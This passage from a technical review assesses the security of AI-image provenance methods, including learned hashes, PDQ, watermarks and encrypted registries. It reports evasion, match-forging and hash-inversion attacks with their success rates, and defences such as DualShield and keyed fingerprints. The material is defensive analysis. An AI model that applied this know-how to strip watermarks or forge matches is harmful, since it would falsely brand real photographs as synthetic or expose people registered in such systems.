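DinoHash did much worse in a later test. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight learned hashes on photographs from ImageNet and MS-COCO and on images from Stable Diffusion. They evaded DinoHash on every picture when they had full knowledge of it. Without that knowledge, they succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for NeuralHash and 73.1% for SSCD. They measured the permitted change differently from Singhi and colleagues and may have allowed more of it, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict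 each other. But the later results are hard to reconcile with the developers' view that adversarial training alone makes evasion extremely difficult for someone who has the model.

Singhi and colleagues do not report how the training affected DinoHash's ordinary detection. Similar training raised the accuracy of their separate classifier of AI images from 66% to 84% under attack at 8 levels, but lowered it from 71% to 64% on unattacked images. A similar loss may partly explain DinoHash's low detection rate in the October 2026 benchmark, though the hash's short length is probably the larger cause.

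### Guarantees against small changes

Certified hashing aims to prove that no change below a certain size can break a match, whereas a test shows only that particular attacks failed. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained hashing networks so that verification software can calculate the most that a small change to an image could alter its hash.

Such a guarantee is of little use if the hash can no longer distinguish between different images. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of CertPHash. One matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, which would mean about 59,000 false matches per lookup in a registry of a million images. The other matched every unrelated pair, which suggests that the threshold was unsuitable for this test. Attackers with full knowledge of the hash also evaded both versions about 94% of the time, using changes larger than the guarantee covers. Yang and colleagues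 themselves report strong results at detecting illegal content.

Sun and colleagues propose a defence called DualShield that works with an existing hash. When someone looks up a picture, the service adds random noise to it and to the stored original, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share p of the noisy comparisons would match, then no change to the submitted picture can reverse the vote if its size is below

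σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and size is the distance over all pixel values, as in the theorem on watermark removal. For example, with σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9987, the guaranteed distance is 0.3.

DualShield's average guarantee is also only about 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 2 levels out of 255 moves the picture a distance of about 3. The changes that defeated every learned descriptor in the October 2026 benchmark could therefore be well outside the guarantee.

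In practice DualShield resisted much larger changes than it guarantees, mainly because the service also alters each picture slightly before publishing it, to move its hash to a safer position. Averaged over the eight hashes, voting alone cut white-box evasion from 98.6% to 43.8%, and adding this alteration cut it to 11.8%. The table also shows how many copies with ordinary edits each hash failed to match.

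| Hash | Evaded, unprotected | Evaded, with DualShield | Ordinary edits missed, unprotected | Ordinary edits missed, with DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoHash | 100% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| NeuralHash | 100% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| SSCD | 100% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 23.6% |
| Average of eight hashes | 98.6% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 6.0% |

Of these three hashes, SSCD gains the most protection from this defence, but it also misses the most copies as a result, mainly cropped and rotated ones. People crop pictures far more often than they attack hashes, so a service could easily miss more copies because of the defence than the defence helps it catch.

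The unprotected hashes missed almost no edited copies in this test, but SSCD missed 29% in the October 2026 benchmark. The edits differed, but the gap also suggests that this test used looser match thresholds than a large registry could use. Stricter thresholds would make evasion easier. The test also reports collision rates of 0.0% for most hashes, but these are rounded to one decimal place and could still mean hundreds of false matches in a registry of a million images.

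DualShield also gives up much of the advantage of a hash. The service has to change each picture before releasing it, so it cannot protect pictures already in circulation. With DinoHash, the altered pictures scored only 0.70 for structural similarity, while TrustMark's scored 0.99 in the October 2026 benchmark. Sun and colleagues call the change imperceptible but also mention visible differences in texture. The repeated comparisons take extra computing and require the stored originals, so they suit checking a few candidates better than searching through billions.

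Jiang, Sun and colleagues present another defence, RD-PHash, designed for services that look for stolen artwork. *RDPHash Slides* reports that RD-PHash does better than CertPHash both after ordinary edits and under attack, but leaves formal guarantees and neural-network hashes to future work.

### Keys, several hashes and limits on queries

A service might try to keep part of its method secret. Kazempourradi and colleagues made a 256-bit hash from DINOv2-S features, with the random directions used to compute its bits serving as a secret key. The hash detected about nine percentage points fewer edited copies than the full features did. The attack prepared on public models still worked without the key, and attackers who knew the key succeeded on every picture.

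The attack works without the key because the share of bits that flip depends on how far the attacker rotates the image's feature vector. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees flips about a quarter of the bits, whatever the key is. Without the key, the attacker can't predict which bits will flip, but the attack doesn't require this.

Keeping the whole network secret should help more. Only 10% of the transfer attacks worked on the ISC21 winner, which the attackers had not used to prepare them, and a company that trains its own copy detector, as Adobe does, could expect a similar rate. But people outside the company then cannot compute fingerprints themselves. They have to send the company every picture they want to check, and other services cannot run the same lookup. Outsiders may also obtain the network anyway, as researchers did when they extracted Apple's NeuralHash from a Mac.

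Limiting queries helps only if the hashing method is secret. The limits need not affect detection or false matches, but they are hard to enforce, because a social network may legitimately look up millions of pictures a day and an attacker can open many accounts. A service can also reveal less in each answer, for example by reporting a match but not the distance between the hashes.

Madden and colleagues suggest flipping a random tenth of the hash's bits to confuse an attacker who is trying to learn from the answers. In their test, this cut the highest evasion rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. If the service also uses the altered hash for matching, however, it can miss many real copies. A tenth of PDQ's bits is about 26, close to the limit of 30, so only copies that differ from their originals by five bits or fewer would still match on average. The shrunken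 copy in Cole's example, which differs by 10 bits, would usually be missed. A looser limit would recover it but allow more false matches.

Storing several different hashes looks more promising. The changes that defeated DINOv2 and SSCD did not affect PDQ, so a registry that accepts a match from any of the three would have caught those pictures. False matches from the separate hashes add up, but the service can compensate by making each threshold a little stricter. Making the false-match target ten times stricter lowered DINOv2-S's detection rate by only about four percentage points. Requiring all the hashes to match would reduce false matches, but an attacker would then need to defeat only one of them.

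Nobody appears to have tested such a combination against an attacker who knows about it. The transfer attack already defeated DINOv2-S and SSCD with a single change, and adding PDQ would make evasion harder but probably not impossible. PDQ also doesn't help with heavily cropped images, leaving the learned descriptor as the only protection.

### Are watermarks any harder to evade?

The October 2026 benchmark did not attack watermarks, so its evasion rates for fingerprints do not show that watermarks are safer. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zhengyuan Jiang and colleagues evaded watermark detectors with changes less visible than those from JPEG compression or blurring. In the only head-to-head test described here, Stable Signature scored 0.0% and DinoHash over 60%, but DinoHash's developers ran the test and chose an older watermark for it.

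Someone with full knowledge of a watermark can restore the original picture by subtracting the mark, so they never need to change the picture more than the watermark did. For PixelSeal at its normal strength, that change is about 46 decibels, close to the 47 decibels that sufficed against every learned descriptor. TrustMark comes with a network for removing its own mark, which its developers built so that people could mark a picture again. An expert with full access can therefore defeat both learned fingerprints and faint watermarks without visibly damaging the picture. PDQ is harder to evade invisibly than either, but much easier to defeat with a crop.

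An attacker must flip more bits to defeat some watermarks than to defeat a perceptual hash. Because watermark keys are random, a service can accept many wrong bits. In a registry of a billion keys, PixelSeal would still identify a picture with 74 of its 256 bits wrong, while PDQ, a hash of the same length, tolerates about 30. Flipping more bits doesn't necessarily require more visible damage, though, since a faint watermark's bits may be easier to flip. TrustMark lacks this advantage because its error correction repairs only about five bits.

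An attacker without the model can still remove many watermarks by regenerating the image, which requires no knowledge of how the watermark works. No one has measured how regeneration affects fingerprints when the picture is rebuilt faithfully, so a private fingerprint might survive this attack when a watermark would not. If a service uses both methods, the attacker has to defeat both. When both models are public, an attacker could look for a single faint change that defeats them together, but no one has published a test of how often that would work.

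## Forged matches and what a stored hash reveals

An attacker can also alter an unrelated picture until it matches a registered one. This requires the registered picture's fingerprint or a way to compute it. How much a service reveals about its fingerprints therefore affects both security and the privacy of the people whose pictures it has registered.

### What a forged match can do

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a minister accepting an envelope of cash. A supporter of the minister makes a faint change to a copy so that it matches a picture in an AI company's registry, then posts the copy. Anyone who looks it up will see the photograph listed as AI-generated. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. The match also leads to a registry record, and through it to the account of someone who had nothing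 to do with the photograph or the forgery.

A forger can also make a generated picture match a registered photograph. Singhi and colleagues want camera makers to use the same system as AI companies, so a fake could be matched to a real camera's record. The fake would fail the cryptographic check in that record, but every recompressed copy of the real photograph would fail it too.

A person can easily expose a match between two unrelated pictures, such as the minister's photograph and a generated bowl of fruit, by looking at them side by side. This is possible only if the service has kept the registered picture and the checking tool shows it. Comparing local details automatically, as in the benchmark's SIFT and RANSAC test, should also reject most of these forgeries because unrelated pictures share few matching points, but nobody appears to have tested it on forged matches.

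An attacker can defeat both checks by getting the service to register a lookalike image. Young and colleagues describe someone who uploads a real photograph to an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change. The tool correctly signs the result as AI-modified, but the photograph then looks fake in a checker that shows only this label. They suggest that the checker also show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area.

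In a fingerprint registry, the newspaper's untouched photograph would probably match the edited copy too, so the attacker would need no knowledge of the fingerprint. The registry entry would be dated after the photograph appeared, but this helps the newspaper only if it can prove when it published.

### Copying a watermark onto a photograph

Forging a watermark can be even easier. TrustMark is public, so anyone can read the identifier in one picture and write it into another. In the October 2026 benchmark, pictures with a TrustMark written into them scored about 42 decibels for similarity to the originals, a difference few viewers would notice. If a service keeps its watermarking method secret, a forger has to extract the pattern from a marked picture. Young and colleagues consider this difficult but possible, especially with machine learning, and give no success rate.

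Adobe stores a fingerprint in each signed manifest to defend against copying, but this defence fails if the forger can match that fingerprint too. The check compares an image with only one fingerprint, so a service can use a looser threshold than it could for a registry search, but this also makes forging easier. If browsers run the check themselves, they need a copy of the fingerprinting network, which an attacker could extract.

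### From aHash to copy detectors

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) traces forged matches back to 2018, when Nick Locascio produced them for aHash. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also forged aHash matches in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020). Struppek and colleagues then forged matches for NeuralHash, and Prokos and colleagues did so for PhotoDNA and PDQ in 2023.

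The early success rates for forging PDQ and PhotoDNA matches were measured with a loose definition of a match. Madden and colleagues cite rates of 83% for PhotoDNA and 100% for PDQ from the 2023 study, counting hashes as a match if up to 30% of their bits differed. For PDQ that is 76 bits, far more than the usual limit of 30. By their measure, the forged PDQ pictures had also changed by about 42% of the range from black to white, which anyone would see.

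Madden and colleagues also tried to forge matches, under the same query limit as in their evasion tests. They counted a forgery as successful only if its hash differed from the target's in at most 10% of bits, and every attempt failed for PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. Like the evasion results, these failures are weak evidence about attackers who have the hashing method, which anyone can get for PDQ.

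Kazempourradi and colleagues tested that case in October 2026. They took product photographs that were not in the registry and tried to make each one match a chosen registered photograph. An attempt succeeded only if that photograph became the closest entry in the registry and passed the match threshold.

| Fingerprint | Edited copies detected | Unrelated photographs bound to their target |
|---|---|---|
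| ISC21 winner | 75.5% | 87% at 4 levels, 100% at 8 |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 60% at 4 levels, 97% at 8 |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 36% at 8 levels |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 6% at 16 levels |
| CLIP | 35.6% | 5% at 8 levels |

As in the evasion tests, the number of levels is the most that any pixel value can change. A cap of 4 levels keeps the peak signal-to-noise ratio above 36 decibels, so the change is hard to see. At 16 levels the ratio fell to 28.9 decibels, which is poor quality, but most attempts to forge a PDQ match still failed. ISCC did slightly better, with 4% of forgeries succeeding.

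The researchers judged these forgeries at a threshold of one false match in a million pairs. Their main setting is ten times stricter, so it could only lower the forgeries' success rates. A registry of a billion pictures would need a much stricter threshold than either. Tightening the threshold makes forging harder but evasion easier.

But these rates are for a target fixed in advance. Someone who only wants a photograph labelled AI-generated can pick whichever registered picture is easiest to match, or have the generator make a suitable one. PDQ's 6% could therefore underestimate how often that attacker would succeed. The test also used only 100 photographs for each setting and no generated images.

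### Why the most robust descriptors are the easiest to forge

Forging a PDQ match takes far more bit flips than evading one. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of 256 bits, so a forger must flip at least 98 of those bits to come within the usual limit of 30, without changing the bits that already agree. Flipping any 32 bits is enough to evade a match.

By the same estimate as for evasion, a forger whose changes are capped at ε levels can reverse 98 wave patterns only if their typical strength is at most

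2ε / √98 ≈ 0.2ε

With a cap of 16, that is about 3.2 levels. The broad patterns of light and dark in a photograph are often much stronger.

Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute copy detectors' high forgery rates to the detectors' smoothness, which helps them tolerate ordinary edits and also makes them easy to evade.

Smoothness does not fully explain this, because DINOv2-S and CLIP are also smooth and just as easy to evade, but matches against them are much harder to forge. The difference probably comes from how far apart each network places unrelated pictures. SSCD's training spreads them out, so the service can accept quite distant copies without many false matches, whereas CLIP needs a strict threshold.

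As a hypothetical example, suppose a copy detector places the descriptors of unrelated pictures at right angles and accepts a match at a cosine of 0.5, or 60 degrees. A forger has to turn a picture's descriptor by 30 degrees. If a general network places unrelated pictures only 60 degrees apart but requires a cosine of 0.95, or about 18 degrees, the forger has to turn the descriptor by about 42 degrees, even though the pictures started closer together. A fingerprint that recognises heavily edited copies has to accept a wide range of pictures as matches, which makes a match easier to forge.

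### Does encrypting the registry prevent forged matches?

Singhi and colleagues write that forged matches are "impossible to achieve in our framework" because their registry is encrypted. Their system uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A lookup works as follows:

1. The user's device computes the picture's DinoHash and encrypts each of the 96 bits.
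2. The server compares these with every encrypted hash in the registry and counts the differing bits, still in encrypted form.
3. It marks each entry as a match if the count is below a limit, such as 8 bits, and combines the results into one encrypted yes or no.
4. Several parties, each holding part of the key, decrypt that answer together.

Encrypting the stored hashes protects only the hashes of pictures that a forger does not have. The DinoHash model is public, so anyone who has a picture can compute its hash. A forger could download a generated picture from social media, or make one with the service and keep it. Singhi and colleagues argue that an attacker has no hash to target, even after a data leak, because no single party can read the stored hashes, but they overlook this easier way to get one.

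Keeping the list of hashes secret removes one option for a forger, who could otherwise search it for the entry closest to the photograph they want to discredit and start the forgery from it.

Singhi and colleagues also rely on adversarial training to make forging difficult for someone who has the model, but they do not describe any of their experiments as a test of forged matches. Sun and colleagues, who later attacked DinoHash, deliberately left forged matches out of their study. How hard it is to forge a DinoHash match therefore remains unknown.

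A dishonest person may not need to alter the photograph. In the encrypted system, the user's device supplies the hash, and nothing shows that it came from the picture in question. Someone could submit the hash of a registered image and claim that the positive answer was about the newspaper's photograph. In a second design, Singhi and colleagues require the user to provide a cryptographic proof that the hash belongs to a particular image. This would stop someone from submitting an invented hash, but a picture altered to match a registered one would still pass.

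Encrypted lookup is also slow. One comparison took 137 milliseconds on a server with 56 virtual processors, so a search of 1,000 entries took more than two minutes. At that rate, a single server would need over four years to search a billion entries. The developers propose spreading the work over many machines, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. They say using the indexes that normally speed up such searches would mean losing perfect privacy, and they concede that the design may not suit large deployments.

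The working prototype reports only whether an image matches something in the registry. That could support labeling a picture as AI-generated, but tracing it to an account would also require the matching record. The second design returns that record. It replaces homomorphic encryption with a registry split among several parties, which Singhi and colleagues say is generally faster.

### Rebuilding a picture from its fingerprint

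Companies have often described perceptual hashes as irreversible. Take It Down, a service run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, lets people report nude pictures of themselves taken before they turned 18. It computes a PDQ hash on the person's device and uploads only the hash. The service told users on its website that nobody could recreate a picture from the hash. Hawkes and colleagues tested that claim.

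Researchers trained a network to turn hashes back into pictures, using 1,000 celebrity portraits and a graphics card from 2015. Training took about 86 hours. They did this for aHash, PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, and report that the rebuilt portraits often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background.

Hawkes and colleagues' measurements are less striking than their pictures. When they rebuilt portraits from PDQ hashes and hashed the results again with PDQ, an average of 54.8% of the bits agreed with the original's. The best case was 69.5%, while a match at the usual limit requires about 88%. Two unrelated pictures also agree in about half of their bits, so the researchers are wrong to argue that even 50% agreement means the network recovered half of the image's features. Under some hashes, different portraits tend to agree in more than half of their bits,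 and the study gives no baseline for them.

Madden and colleagues were more sceptical after running a similar test on images of handwritten digits, celebrity faces and varied objects. Inversion failed on the objects. It partly worked on digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA's long hashes, and nobody could have recognised the person from the rebuilt face. They suggest that the network mostly learns what a typical digit or face looks like. Hawkes and colleagues trained their network to produce realistic pictures, so some of the convincing detail may be invented.

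The October 2026 benchmark is more informative for a registry because it tested varied product photographs and included a chance baseline. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a decoder on the fingerprints of about 100,000 other photographs, then used it to reconstruct a 64 by 64 thumbnail of each of 5,000 registered ones. The thumbnails made from learned descriptors showed recognisable colours, layout and type of object. The researchers then used each thumbnail as a query to test whether it retrieved the right photograph.

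| Source of the thumbnail | Correctly identified among 5,000 |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| DINOv2-S | 1.7% |
| SSCD | 0.9% |
| PDQ | 0.2% |
| Guessing | 0.02% |

Even the best result is wrong 98 times in 100, so a stolen descriptor rarely identifies the exact picture. But picking one photograph out of 5,000 is a demanding test, and a thumbnail that fails it can still reveal a lot. If someone used a generator to make sexual or medical images, a rough outline beside their account name could be enough to harm them. Hawkes and colleagues also cite Struppek and colleagues' finding that a classifier could predict what kind of thing a picture showed from its NeuralHash alone, with up to 52% accuracy in some tests.

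Someone who already has a copy of a picture doesn't need to reconstruct it from a stolen fingerprint. They can compute the picture's fingerprint and look for a match among the stolen ones. If the registry links fingerprints to accounts, this could show who made an anonymous political cartoon. Fingerprints are designed for this kind of matching, so a better hash would make the result more reliable.

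An attacker can get some of these fingerprints without breaking into a server, because C2PA puts the soft-binding value in the manifest, where anyone with the manifest can read it. This matters little while the picture is attached, but the manifest may remain public after the owner has withdrawn the picture.

### What secrecy costs

Kazempourradi and colleagues advise services to keep raw descriptors on their own servers and publish only an opaque identifier or a keyed fingerprint. This does not weaken detection, but a browser must then send the company the picture or a fingerprint of it to check for a copied watermark. A break-in would still expose the whole registry.

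A keyed fingerprint, such as the benchmark's 256-bit version of DINOv2-S, offers some protection against both forged matches and leaks from stored hashes, but it lowers detection from 61.2% to 51.9%. A decoder trained with a different key could produce only an average picture and identified 0.0% of the photographs. One trained with the right key identified 0.8%, about half the rate for the full features.

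The service then has to keep the key secret indefinitely. If the key leaks, anyone can use it to decode the fingerprints in manifests that are already public, and changing the key does not protect those fingerprints. The researchers also caution that one decoder's failure does not prove that inversion is impossible. Someone who collected many published pictures with their keyed fingerprints might be able to estimate the key.

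The key is unlikely to prevent forged matches, just as it did not prevent evasion. A forger can bring a picture's features closer to the target's without knowing the key, and more bits of the two hashes will then match, whatever the key is.

Madden and colleagues proposed flipping a random tenth of a hash's bits to counter evasion. This also spoiled their reconstructions of images from hashes, but it causes the same increase in missed copies.

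For Take It Down, Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing else. They had not built it, and they knew of no existing protocol suited to comparing a small list of reported pictures with billions of pictures on platforms through a third party. Ordinary private set intersection finds only identical entries, so recognising an edited copy whose hash differs by a few bits would require measuring distances between hashes under encryption. The DinoHash system does this, but it requires heavy computation.

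### Secrecy against public checking

Many of these protections depend on limiting who can compute or search fingerprints, but people need that access to check a picture for themselves. Young and colleagues note the same conflict for watermarks, where secrecy improves security but complicates public verification. The law also limits how much a company can keep secret. Young and colleagues describe California's AI Transparency Act as requiring providers of generative systems to offer the public a tool that detects content from those systems.

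A company could meet such a duty with a web page that accepts pictures and keeps the fingerprinting method hidden, but visitors would have to trust its answers. A forger could also use the page to test altered photographs, since even a yes or no reveals whether an attempt has worked. Young and colleagues recommend protecting public watermark detectors against such probing with safeguards such as several watermarks or separate keys. They also describe restricting access to trusted groups, such as journalists and social media platforms. That would slow forgers, but ordinary readers would have to rely on those groups.

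Digital signatures avoid the conflict between public checking and preventing forgery by using two keys. The signer creates signatures with a secret key and publishes a second key that can only check them. Fingerprints have no equivalent, so anyone who can compute a picture's fingerprint and compare it with the registered one can also keep adjusting a picture until it matches.
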